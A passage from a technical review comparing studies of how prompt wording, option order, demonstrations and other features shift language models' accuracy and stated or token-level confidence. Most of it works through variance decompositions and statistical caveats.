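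The two sets of figures are compatible. With three judges, the overall average contains three times as many item-by-judge draws as item draws, so the projection divides the interaction by an extra factor of three. In single ratings, the interaction was 2.5 times as large as the variation among items within a category. A third of that is about 0.8, which matches the ratio in the second version (16.7% against 20.8%). Differences between the judges' averages make up so much of the variance of the overall average because they don't shrink as the number of items grows.

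### Half of the variance in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues reached what looks like a very different conclusion about prompts. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared the original questions with 15 altered versions:

- six changes to words and spacing, such as typos, split words and the removal of common words like "the"
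- three kinds of padding, which put quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt
- three additions, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- three kinds of paraphrase written by GPT-4o

For each model and benchmark, the variance in correctness is the sum of an item component and a prompt component. The item component is the variance of the items' success rates, and the prompt component is the average variance within an item. If a model gets a question right under 12 of 16 prompts, the variance within that item is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. If it is right every time or wrong every time, the variance is zero.

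The prompt component was roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models, large and small. The two commercial models had a smaller total variance, but the prompt component was still more than about a quarter of it. Variation within items made up more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items were the larger part on the other four benchmarks.

With only one run per prompt, the prompt component includes any variation between identical calls. Romanou and colleagues assumed this variation was negligible because the models were close to deterministic, and they ran Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of zero.

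### Reconciling half with half a percent

The 0.5% and the "half" come from different calculations. Messing's 0.5% is the variance of a shift that applies to every question and every model. The prompt component in Brittlebench combines shifts shared by all questions, shifts specific to some of them, combinations of the two, and any variation between runs. In the twelve-cell example, the Brittlebench split assigns 48% of the variance to the prompt, and about two-thirds of that comes from effects shared by all three items.

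Romanou and colleagues describe their model as nested, with each altered version belonging to a single question. This makes some sense for typos, since the misspelt letters differ from question to question. But padding the prompt with five quotation marks at each end is the same change for every question, so the data are crossed with respect to padding and would support a crossed analysis.

The published averages allow a rough variance decomposition. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks ranges from 21.9% with added quotation marks to 46.7% with one kind of paraphrase. The variance of the 16 averages (the original and the 15 altered versions) is 0.0043. The model's accuracy averages 39% across the versions, so the total variance of its right and wrong answers is about 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.24. The shared effect of the prompt therefore accounts for about 2% of the total variance.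 For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 0.2%.

| Correctness | Effects shared by all items | All variation within items |
|---|---|---|
| Three models on MMLU (Messing) | 2% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Brittlebench) | about 2% | half or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Brittlebench) | about 0.2% | more than about 25% |

The first row adds up Messing's components in the same way. The shared part combines wording (0.5%) and wording by model (1.5%), because Brittlebench analyses one model at a time. Adding the item-by-wording component and the residual brings the total to 29%.

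The Brittlebench figures for shared effects are probably too low, because the effects of an alteration that helps on one benchmark and hurts on another cancel in an average over all six. But even if the figure for Llama were several times higher, it would still be far less than half. The way the two studies pool effects therefore explains most of the apparent contradiction.

Two-thirds of Messing's 29% is the residual, which includes random sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The components that involve wording add up to only about 10%, compared with more than half for MMLU in Brittlebench. Some of this gap may come from variation between runs in Brittlebench, but Brittlebench's alterations were also harsher. With its default settings, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, whereas Messing's wordings were fluent paraphrases of the instructions. The studies also used different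 models, and several of Brittlebench's were small. The two studies don't show how much each of these differences contributes.

The small shared effects in the table are also compatible with a prompt that shifts *confidence* equally on every question. Suppose one of two templates lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by the same amount on all questions, enough to turn 10% of the answers from right to wrong. The variance within each of those items is 0.25, and it is zero for the rest, so the average is 0.025. The templates' accuracies are 10 points apart, or 5 points on either side of their mean, so the shared effect has a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. That is a tenth of the variation within items. The other nine-tenths would appear as an item-by-template interaction, despite the uniform shift in confidence.

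A shift in confidence across all items changes only the answers that were already close, so it looks item-specific when the outcome is correctness. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not capture changes in confidence. They chose correctness partly because some models do not provide token probabilities.

### Other things that change a share

The share of variance attributed to prompts depends on which prompts are in the experiment. Romanou and colleagues point out that a more aggressive set of alterations would automatically raise their scores, so models can be compared only on the same set. Some of their alterations were far more damaging than others. On a set of programming tasks outside the main analysis, changes to words and spacing lowered the accuracy of Qwen-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the broken words into its code and the code wouldn't run.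 The estimated prompt effect would be large in an experiment with many alterations of this kind and might be almost zero in one with only paraphrases.

Adding a mild level can just as easily lower the share. If the experimenter adds a third order to the twelve-cell example, one that puts the correct option in the middle and has an effect of zero, the variance of the order effects falls from 0.36 to 0.24, even though the model is as sensitive to order as before.

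The share for order depends on which items are used, because the variance among items is part of the denominator. If the three items in the example were twice as far apart in difficulty, with effects of +2, 0 and −2, the share for order would drop from 28% to 11%, even though moving the correct option would still change the log-odds by the same amount.

This may partly explain why MMLU and GPQA had such high prompt shares. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have nearly mastered these benchmarks, so that most of the remaining differences come from how the models handle surface changes. Mastery could have this effect within a single model if its few remaining errors depend on the prompt. But guessing could produce the same pattern, since GPQA's graduate-level questions are hard for small models, and a change of prompt can easily change an answer that is little more than a guess.

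Messing repeated the safety experiment on a smaller scale, with 24 of the items, three wordings, five repeats and three different panels of judges. The first row below is the original experiment:

| Judges | Items | Item | Item by judge | Item by wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 141 | 22% | 44% | 4.0% |
| The same three | 24 | 52% | 24% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 26% | 61% | 0.5% |
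| Three open models | 24 | 47% | 28% | 0.6% |

With the same judges, cutting the items from 141 to 24 almost halves the item-by-judge share. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", so a set of 24 items may contain only a few that judges could disagree on, and the result depends heavily on which ones. With the same items, the item-by-judge share varies from 24% to 61% between panels, and the item-by-wording share is about ten times as large for the original judges as for either of the other panels. Messing concludes from the 61% that the disagreement doesn't come from including weaker judges. A researcher therefore can't look up a single number for the prompt's share of the variance in safety ratings and apply it to other judges.

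The response format can change the shares as much as the judges do. In an experiment on political ideology, Messing had the same three judges either rate replies for conservatism from 1 to 5 or choose between two replies. Differences between items within a category made up 72% of the variance in the ratings but only 13% in the choices, while differences between the judges' averages made up 2% in the ratings and 21% in the choices. The two tasks also presented the replies differently, so the format may not be the only cause. Still, this is another reason not to transfer shares from answers to stated confidence.

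Having few levels also makes the variance estimate imprecise. An estimate based on five wordings has four degrees of freedom. Even with no other noise and normally distributed wording effects, the 95% interval for the variance runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. For the shared effect of wording on MMLU, that interval would run from about 0.2% to 4% of the total. With 30 wordings, the interval would be 0.63 to 1.8 times the estimate.

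In simulations, Messing found that three or more wordings keep the bias in the wording component below about 4%, and he recommends using at least three. Low bias means that errors cancel over many experiments, but the estimate from a single experiment can still be far off. In his ideology ratings, the estimated variance for wording was zero, with an interval up to 0.018, or about 1.5% of the total variance. The interval for the residual, which was estimated from tens of thousands of ratings, was only 0.110 to 0.112. The precision of the wording estimate depends on the number of wordings, not the number of calls, so a large experiment can estimate some components very precisely and wording poorly.

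The last choice is the link function, which connects the sum of the effects to the probability of an answer. Messing's main analysis adds the effects directly to the probability of a "safe" rating. When he used a logistic model, which adds them to the log-odds, the item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87% and the item-by-wording share fell from 4.0% to 2.8%. For the pairwise choices about ideology, the same change left the item-by-judge share almost unchanged and raised the item-by-wording share from 4.7% to 7.9%, so no simple rule converts shares from one model to the other.

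The 87% share for item-by-judge variance is hard to interpret. A logistic model treats each rating as a weighted coin toss, with a variance set by convention at π²/3, or 3.29. That variance was 1.8% of the total, so the total must be about 183 and the item-by-judge variance about 159. This implies a standard deviation of 12.6 in log-odds, which corresponds to odds of roughly 300,000 to 1. Each judge rated each item only 120 times, which is far too few to estimate odds that high.

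The likely cause is that judges gave many items the same rating all 120 times. If every rating is "safe", higher log-odds always fit the data slightly better, so the ratings alone set no upper limit. The size of the component then depends largely on the assumption that the effects follow a normal distribution. Messing warns that the exact shares shouldn't be carried over to other scales or to tasks with a different proportion of safe replies.

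Experiments that record token probabilities avoid this problem, because the analyst can convert each probability directly to log-odds instead of inferring a confidence of 0.80 from a series of right and wrong answers.

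## What crossed experiments on accuracy found

Most experiments that cross several prompt features record whether each answer is right, not how confident the model is in it. They can detect a change in confidence only if it changes the answer. Within that limit, they are the best evidence on which features matter and whether a feature changes accuracy in the same direction across models.

### Instructions, demonstrations and calibration

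Weber and colleagues ran an early version of the design in 2023. Their task was natural language inference, in which the model reads a passage and a claim, then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The 600 items came from ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. Weber and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA models at four sizes, along with an Alpaca version of each, which had extra training in following instructions.

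| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Model size | 7, 13, 30 or 65 billion parameters |
| Instruction tuning | no, yes |
| Calibration of the output | no, yes |
| Number of demonstrations | 2, 5 |
| Labels of the demonstrations | balanced, random, all the same |
| Task of the demonstrations | same as the question, different |
| Templates of the demonstrations | same as the question, mixed |
| Quality of the instructions | low-scoring, high-scoring |
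| Choice among similar instructions | two versions |

These levels multiply to 1,536 setups but only 96 different kinds of prompt, because model size, instruction tuning and calibration account for a factor of 16.

To estimate main effects, Weber and colleagues regressed accuracy on one feature at a time, separately for each model size. For a feature with two levels, the slope is the difference between the two average accuracies. Instruction quality had the largest effect at every size. The larger models scored from below chance to 67%, depending on the setup.

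The design partly guaranteed the large effect of instructions. Weber and colleagues first tried 15 instruction templates on the same dataset, then used the two best and the two worst as the levels of the quality feature. The effect is therefore a gap between extremes and a poor guide to how much two ordinary templates differ. When Weber and colleagues compared two templates with similar scores, the average effect was positive for some models and negative for others.

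The templates also differed in their label words. The high-scoring ones used "true, false, or inconclusive" and "yes, no, or maybe", while one of the low-scoring ones used "guaranteed, possible, or impossible". The experiment can't separate the effect of these labels from the effect of the surrounding wording.

### Counting interactions

Weber and colleagues then fitted an ANOVA with all two-way and three-way interactions and counted the significant ones involving each feature. Calibration had eight, and instruction quality also had many. The number of demonstrations and the balance of their labels had few or none, so Weber and colleagues consider the small gains from these features dependable.

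Counting significant interactions gives large and tiny ones the same weight. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the interaction between calibration, instruction quality and the task of the demonstrations had a coefficient of 0.037 in a follow-up regression on accuracy. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the interaction between calibration, instruction quality and instruction tuning had a coefficient of 0.002. Both count as significant, although the first coefficient is about 18 times as large as the second.

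Significance also depends on the amount of data. For an effect with one degree of freedom and a small share of the variance, *F* is roughly that share multiplied by the number of observations. An interaction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance has an *F* of about 1 with 1,000 observations, far too low to be significant, but about 100 with 100,000 observations. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which measured emotion ratings instead of accuracy, ran every prompt 190 times and treated each run as a separate participant. All the interactions were significant, but each accounted for a small share of the variance.

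The number of features in the design also affects how many significant interactions are found. Eight features have 28 two-way and 56 three-way interactions, 84 in total, and Weber and colleagues' significance threshold of 0.00059 is about 0.05 divided by 84. Adding features would add possible interactions with calibration but also make each test stricter. A feature with few significant interactions may therefore have a stable effect, or the test may have been too weak to detect its interactions.

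### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two instructions can give the same accuracy while the model gets different questions right. To detect this, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, compared the answers to each item using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they match only as often as chance would produce. The test applies the 96 kinds of prompt to 600 items from ANLI and 600 from MNLI, an older inference dataset. On ANLI, the highest kappa for any feature in any of the eight LLaMA and Alpaca models was 0.75. If chance agreement is one in three, a kappa of 0.75 means 83% of the answers matched.

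Switching between similar instructions had little consistent effect on average accuracy, but kappa was low, so many individual answers changed. Some of the disagreement may come from the demonstrations, which Weber and colleagues drew at random. Still, average accuracy alone would have made the choice between those instructions look unimportant.

### Thousands of prompts per question

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, crossed five features on multiple-choice questions:

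- 13 wordings of the instructions
- 6 ways of labelling the options, including capital letters, Greek letters and keyboard symbols
- 7 separators between the options, such as a comma, a line break or "OR"
- 6 option orders (an appendix lists 7)
- either no demonstrations or five

This gives 6,552 prompts per item. The 7,800 items consist of 100 from each of 78 datasets, and the five open models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. One diagram describes the prompts as a sample of the possible combinations, but the total of more than 250 million replies is about what a full crossing would produce.

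Habba and colleagues estimated each level's effect by averaging accuracy over all the levels of the other features. For Mistral-7B, average accuracy differed by 8 points between the best and worst wordings. Each wording's average covers 504 combinations of the other features, so the gap doesn't come from one unusual combination. OLMoE did best with Greek letters, which ranked third for Mistral-7B.

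Mistral also did consistently better with the original prompt. In 35 of MMLU's 57 subjects, its accuracy with that prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts. If the original prompt were no better than a random one and the scores were normally distributed, you would expect this in about 9 subjects. The subjects share a template, so they aren't 57 independent tests, but a benchmark that uses only this template will probably overestimate how well Mistral does with other prompts.

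The widest range was on HellaSwag, where OLMoE's accuracy went from 1% to 99%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score of 1%. A strong preference for one position could explain both extremes, because some of the option orders put the correct answer first on every question and others put it last. A model that nearly always picked the first option would score close to 100% when the correct answer was first and close to 0% when it was last. The scoring could also have contributed, since it matched each reply to the option with the most similar meaning.

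The other orders are harder to interpret because sorting the options alphabetically or by length puts the correct answer in different positions on different questions. If sorting by length changes accuracy, the cause could be the position of the correct answer or the progression from short options to long ones.

### What joint variation adds

In *DOVE*, the range of accuracies across prompts was narrower with five demonstrations than with none. Tests of one feature at a time could not have shown this interaction between demonstrations and the rest of the prompt. One likely reason for it is that demonstrations show the model how to format the answer, which would prevent some of the badly formed replies that cause large spreads. The reduction was small for some datasets, and in the datasets Habba and colleagues plotted, the range with demonstrations was still more than 20 points.

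Their data also helped show how a developer who can test only a limited number of combinations of prompt and item might choose a prompt. One strategy is to use the prompt with the highest observed accuracy. Another is to combine the wording, separator and other features that each did best on average, even if nobody has tested that combination. The second strategy did better until the number of observations reached tens of millions, and it did about as well as a linear regression without interactions.

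The result shows that main effects are large enough to be a useful guide. It doesn't show that interactions are small, because the second strategy has another advantage in that it averages over many prompts, while the highest observed score is often high by luck. The result is also consistent with the finding by Sclar and colleagues that improving a format one step at a time is unlikely to lead to the best one, because each of their steps compared only two formats.

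Habba and colleagues didn't publish an analysis of variance, so there are no variance shares to compare with those from other studies. The full 2-terabyte version of their dataset includes token-level probabilities for the prompts and replies, while the smaller version has only replies and scores. An analyst could use these probabilities to repeat the crossed analysis with confidence as the outcome, after finding the answer within each reply. One sample reply begins "The size depends on", so the first token's probability would not measure confidence in the answer.

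### Does sensitivity fall as models master a task?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models stop being sensitive to prompts once they master a task. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, with 24 prompts per item. The prompts combined four features: the paraphrase (two versions), the number of demonstrations (two or four), the temperature (two settings), and the noise (none, spaces replaced with another character, or random strings added at both ends).

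Two of the features appear in their ANOVA tables as "template" and "prompt variation". The published *F* values and sums of squares imply that the template has two levels and that prompt variation has three on five of the six datasets, so "template" seems to mean the paraphrase and "prompt variation" seems to mean the noise. If so, the paraphrase had no significant effect on accuracy in any dataset, and the noise had a significant effect in four. Temperature had no significant effect in any dataset, and the number of demonstrations had a significant effect in three.

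The largest share of the variance was 0.5%, for prompt variation on RewardBench, which tests how well models judge replies. That share still implies a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between the levels, because individual right and wrong answers vary so much.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes act as arbitrary noise, but their ANOVA can't establish this. It has no terms for the question or the model, so any effect that differs between questions or models goes into the residual. Neither version of the table includes interactions between the prompt features, and the *F* values are the same in both. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-20b gave the same answer under all 24 prompts for only 56% of the questions, and almost none of that inconsistency shows up in the main effects.

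Their central finding is that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the 54 pairs of model and dataset. Consistency here is the share of items on which all 24 answers agree. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, accuracy was 95–97% and consistency was 81–94%.

A ceiling on accuracy could produce this pattern even if prompts affected the model just as strongly on easy tasks. Suppose that a task has two possible answers and that the average log-odds of the correct one vary between items, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2. On every item, the 24 prompts move the log-odds by up to 1.5 in either direction. The top answer changes only on items whose average is within 1.5 of zero. Making the task easier raises the averages, so fewer items are that close:

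| Accuracy with a typical prompt | Same answer under all 24 prompts | If all items were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 76% | 56% | 0.1% |
| 92% | 76% | 14% |
| 97% | 88% | 48% |

Consistency nearly doubles, although the effect of the prompt on the log-odds stays the same. The 88% value is also in the middle of the range that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found on IMDB.

They tried to rule out a trivial explanation by comparing their results with a random baseline like the one in the last column. That baseline gives every item the same chance of success under every prompt. Real benchmarks contain items that a model nearly always gets right and items it nearly always gets wrong, which is enough to beat the baseline. The comparison therefore doesn't show that prompts matter less on easy tasks.

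A similar limit seems to apply at the bottom of the scale. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also examined an existing benchmark of questions about tables. On its financial dataset, FinQA, the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 4% but had the highest robustness of all 14 models. The benchmark measures robustness by how little each item's score varies, so a model that fails every time counts as perfectly robust.

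A ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the questions, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b, although their accuracies differed by only a point. The larger model may have been more confident in its answers or less affected by the prompts. To tell whether models are less sensitive to prompts on tasks they have mastered, researchers would need to measure the shift in log-odds on easy and hard tasks. The accuracy results support the narrower conclusion that users will see fewer changed answers on tasks where a model rarely makes mistakes.

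### Set membership and Shapley values

In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a word or number belonged to a set of three or four elements. The task is so simple that there is little doubt about whether two prompts are equivalent. They built 3,024 questions from 22 sets, using every order of the elements, and crossed them with 2,880 templates, some in English and some in Python, for 8.7 million prompts per model and 61 million in total.

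Average accuracy was 98.6%, but the models made roughly 800,000 errors. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that East was not in "(Hearts, Clubs, Spades)" but gave the wrong answer for "(Hearts, Spades, Clubs)". The models always gave their most likely reply, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

One group of 480 templates crossed six features. One feature, which Hergert and colleagues call the arrangement, was the choice between "Does the set contain the element?" and "Is the element contained in the set?" The others were the choice between "set" and "list", the word for an element, the verb, the quotation marks and the punctuation of the list.

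The researchers estimated each feature's contribution to a template's accuracy using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation adds the features of a prompt one at a time and records how much each changes the expected accuracy. A feature's effect can depend on which features were added before it, so the calculation averages over all possible orders.

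The twelve-cell example shows how this differs from ANOVA. Its overall average is 1.0 in log-odds, and the average for T+O+ is 1.9, so there is a difference of 0.9 to explain:

- **Template first.** The average for T+ is 1.2, so the template gets 0.2. Adding the option order raises the average to 1.9, so the order gets 0.7.
- **Order first.** The average for O+ is 1.6, so the order gets 0.6. Adding the template gives it the remaining 0.3.

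The Shapley values are the averages, 0.25 for the template and 0.65 for the order. ANOVA gives 0.2 for the template, 0.6 for the order and 0.1 for their interaction, which the Shapley method splits equally between the two features.

Shapley values have a sign and use the units of the outcome, so they show direction better than variance shares do, but they separate main effects from interactions less cleanly. In the imaginary Model 3, neither feature made any difference on average, because each reversed the effect of the other. Its confidence for the first prompt was 0.80, 0.10 above the average, and the Shapley method would give 0.05 to each feature. An analyst who ranked features by the average size of their Shapley values would conclude that both mattered, without learning that they mattered only in combination. ANOVA would assign all the variance to the interaction.

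Hergert and colleagues found that the most important feature differed from model to model. The effect of arrangement was consistent across many templates within a model, but not between models. Some models did much better when the set came first, and others when the element came first.

### Crossed designs from 2026

Several experiments from 2026 found that combinations of factors affected accuracy more than the factors' average effects suggested. *PILAPS* (2026) tested whether eight models understood implied meanings in English and Chinese, using three variants of each prompt. The variants had no overall effect on accuracy, but they made more difference when the prompt asked for reasoning than when it asked only for an answer.

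*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 replies that were either safe or unsafe. The scaffold, the software that manages a model's prompts and actions, accounted for 0.5% of the variance. The interaction between model, scaffold and benchmark accounted for about 0.8%, so a scaffold's average effect poorly predicts its effect on a particular model and benchmark.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) crossed rewordings with four orders of the answer options. It included only items that the model had answered correctly in all four orders before the rewording. Of the 32 rewordings that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in exactly one, and none did so in all four.

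Wording and order could have additive effects on confidence even when they seem to interact strongly in their effects on accuracy. Suppose the correct answer's log-odds in the four orders are 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3, and the rewording lowers each of them by 0.5. Only the last falls below zero, so the model makes an error only in that order.

Changing one feature at a time would miss such cases. *RegioZH* (2026), a test of regional varieties of Chinese, checked wording and option order separately. Across three wordings, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 0.87 points. Shuffling the position of the correct answers had little effect on overall results.

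In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), forecasts of a judge's accuracy were off by about 4.5 points when they used only one presentation order, compared with 1.2 to 2.4 points for the crossed design.

The newer studies also calculate variance shares more carefully. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) uses omega-squared, which subtracts the share an effect would be expected to get from noise alone. In the twelve-cell example, with the three-way term as the residual, this reduces the share for order from 28% to 26% and the share for the template from 3% to 1%. The pathology study uses its first ANOVA to generate hypotheses and bases its conclusions only on effects that recur in a larger experiment and on new models and data. This is a sensible precaution with four features, five benchmarks and many possible interactions.

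*SafetyRepro* (2026) compares the variance due to implementation with the variance due to the model. Its implementation share is the sum of the main effects of template, decoding method and number of demonstrations, but it puts their interactions with the model in a separate category. Those interactions determine whether changing the template alters the ranking of the models, so a small implementation share doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

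### Which directions are stable?

Demonstrations have the most stable effects, although the evidence is limited. Going from two to five demonstrations raised accuracy slightly for the LLaMA models, and going from none to five reduced the effects of other features in *DOVE*. Giving all the demonstrations the same label, or taking them from a different task, lowered the accuracy of the larger LLaMA models. All these changes affect the information the prompt gives about the task, so similar effects across models are not surprising.

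Features that carry no such information rarely affect accuracy in the same direction across models. The best way to label the options differed between OLMoE and Mistral, and the best arrangement of a question about sets also differed between models. Weber and colleagues found that the same instruction wordings tended to do well with all eight of their LLaMA and Alpaca models, but Alpaca models are LLaMA models with extra training, so this result covers only one family. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found no significant average effect of paraphrasing across nine models from six families.

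A model can be strongly biased toward one option position, but *BayesJudge* found that the strength of this bias varied greatly between judges. An average over several models is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of option order on any one of them.

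## Experiments in which confidence is the outcome

Suppose a model judges two true-or-false questions under two templates and gives the correct answers these probabilities:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Change in log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | −2.74 | Right both times |
| Question 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.08 | Right, then wrong |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, entirely because of question 2. In log-odds, question 2 accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance within items, and question 1 accounts for the rest. A researcher who recorded only right and wrong answers would conclude that the template mattered for question 2 and not for question 1. The experimenter has to record the confidence itself, because the result depends on how close each probability was to 0.5, and no formula can recover that from right and wrong answers.

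### Changing the request for an answer or for a confidence

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, using 1,000 questions from each of four open-ended question sets. They wrote ten instructions to vary the prompt. Five begin with "Answer the question" and five with "Provide an answer" or similar words, and each asks for a brief answer.

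The robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across the prompts, computed for each question and averaged over the questions. A score of 1 means that no question's confidence changed between prompts. The lowest possible score is 0.5, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

Stated confidence scored 0.986, so it typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. Xia and colleagues then kept the request for an answer fixed and changed the request for a confidence in seven ways. The score fell to 0.913, so stated confidence typically varied by 8.7 points, about six times as much.

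The first figure, 0.986, is high partly because of the procedure. The model answers the question, and then a second prompt asks how confident it is. Xia and colleagues point out that the answers mostly stayed the same, so the second prompt was nearly identical each time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how stated confidence responds to the wording of the request for it.

The second figure includes some variation that may not come from the model. The seven requests used three number scales, three nouns ("probability", "confidence" and "certainty") and two lists of phrases. The researchers converted "Almost Certain" to 0.95, so a model that always picked the top of the scale would appear 5 points less confident with phrases than with numbers. The "certainty" prompt is also printed with a scale from 0 to 10, although the text describes one from 0 to 1. If the researchers ran it as printed,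 the noun and the scale changed together, and their effects can't be separated.

Neither average shows the large changes on some questions. When the researchers asked Mistral-123B which element has the symbol Ti, it gave the same answer under all ten instructions but stated a confidence of 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The probability of the answer's tokens, adjusted for length, stayed between 0.79 and 1.00.

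The measure also excludes any prompt whose answer differed in meaning from the answer to the default prompt. This removed 12% of the prompts on TriviaQA and 36% on PopQA, which has the lowest accuracy of the four question sets. Confidence is probably least stable on questions where the answer changes, so the scores are likely higher than they would be if all ten prompts were included.

### Shared shifts and correlation

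Like a variance share, the robustness score has no sign. A correlation has a different gap. Here are two imaginary models that give four questions the same confidence under a first prompt and then respond differently to a second:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average | Robustness | Correlation with first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, both models | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | – | – |
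| Second prompt, model A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Second prompt, model B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.6 |

Every reading changes by 20 points, so both models have a robustness of 0.90. Model A's correlation is perfect even though its confidence fell on every question. The calculation subtracts each prompt's average from its readings, which removes any shift shared by all the questions. Only the difference between the averages shows that model A has a shared shift and model B doesn't.

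Xia and colleagues also correlated the stated confidences from each pair of their seven requests and found higher correlations in larger models, which they describe as more stable. The correlations show that larger models ranked the questions more consistently. But a large model could rank the questions identically under two requests and still state confidences 20 points higher under one of them.

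The existing data would support a better analysis. The ten instructions nearly form a full set of pairings between two openings and five requests for brevity, and the researchers ran all of them on the same questions. An analyst could estimate the average effect of each part of the instruction and how much that effect varies between questions, although the dropped prompts would leave gaps.

### Criticism, praise and a toaster

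Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that 30 open models stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probability of the chosen option's token. For three of the models, they also added a remark to the start of the prompt on eight tasks. Some remarks criticized the model's last answer, some praised the model, and some were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

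| Remark | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Approving, critical and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence significantly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tone of a prompt can inflate confidence, but much of the increase may come from having any extra text before the question. Approval raised confidence by 0.15 more than an irrelevant remark did, and criticism raised it by 0.04 less. The researchers don't report whether either difference is significant.

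The increase was also far from universal. The published test statistics imply that the effect of criticism had a standard deviation of about 0.39 across the 24 combinations of model and task, about twice its average of 0.18. If the effects were normally distributed, criticism lowered stated confidence in about a third of the combinations. The experiment also included only three models, which limits any claim about models in general.

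The remarks must also have changed how confidence varied from question to question, because a uniform rise in stated confidence would not have lowered the correlations. They could have pushed more scores up against the maximum of 10, where they bunch together, or changed the token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues don't report the token probabilities for these prompts, so the cause is unclear.

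A separate experiment tested whether removing the request for a confidence score changed the token probabilities. For models trained to follow instructions, the average probability did not change significantly (0.875 with the request, 0.881 without). For base models, which lack this training, it rose from 0.596 to 0.617 with one template and from 0.569 to 0.617 with another. In the printed examples, the second template also lost a paragraph of instructions, so the first template's 2-point rise is the better estimate of the effect of the request alone.

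Accuracy didn't change significantly in any of these comparisons, so a study that measured only accuracy would have found no effect on the base models, even though their confidence shifted.

### The reading as a feature

These results are a reason to include the confidence measure as another factor in the design, with token probability and stated confidence as its levels. The average difference between the two measures is not very informative because they use different scales. The interactions are more useful because they show whether changing the template or option order affects both measures or only one.

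Unlike option order, a request for a confidence score can interfere with the measurement. If it comes before the answer, it can alter the answer's token probabilities, as it did in the base models. Asking after the answer avoids this, because a language model computes each token's probability only from the text before it.

A comparison of readings also has to allow for how much each one varies in general. The next table uses results from Xia and colleagues, averaged over their four question sets. The first column is the typical variation across the ten instructions. The second is roughly how much larger the gap between two confidences is when the answers differ in meaning than when they mean the same thing.

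| Reading | Change of instruction (points) | Change of answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 5 | 18 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 1 | 4 |
| P(True) | 6 | 23 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 6 |

Platt scaling passes the first reading through a fixed curve, fitted in advance to make it match accuracy better. It adds no information about the question, yet it cuts the variation between prompts from 5 points to 1 by squeezing all the numbers closer together. Stated confidence looks equally robust, but it also hardly moves when the answer changes. For all four readings, changing the instruction has about a quarter of the effect of changing the answer. (This doesn't hold for all ten methods. For SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the two figures are 12 and 18.)

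The two main measures of confidence, the log-probability of the answer and the model's stated confidence, are also only weakly correlated from question to question. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that the log-probability of the answer explained 8.4% of the variance in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10%. The model's internal activations just after the answer explained 38%, so at least some of the remaining variance is systematic.

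Kumaran and colleagues also altered the model's activations. Altering them just after the answer substantially changed the model's stated confidence, but altering them where the model produces the first token of its answer had no effect. This suggests that the model computes its stated confidence by evaluating the finished answer rather than simply reporting the probability it gave to that answer.

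The 8.4% means that nobody can assume a new template would shift both readings equally. It doesn't rule this out, though, because it describes differences between questions under one prompt. If option order accounts for 58% of the within-item variance in token log-odds, its share for stated confidence could be similar or close to zero, and only an experiment that records both readings can determine which.

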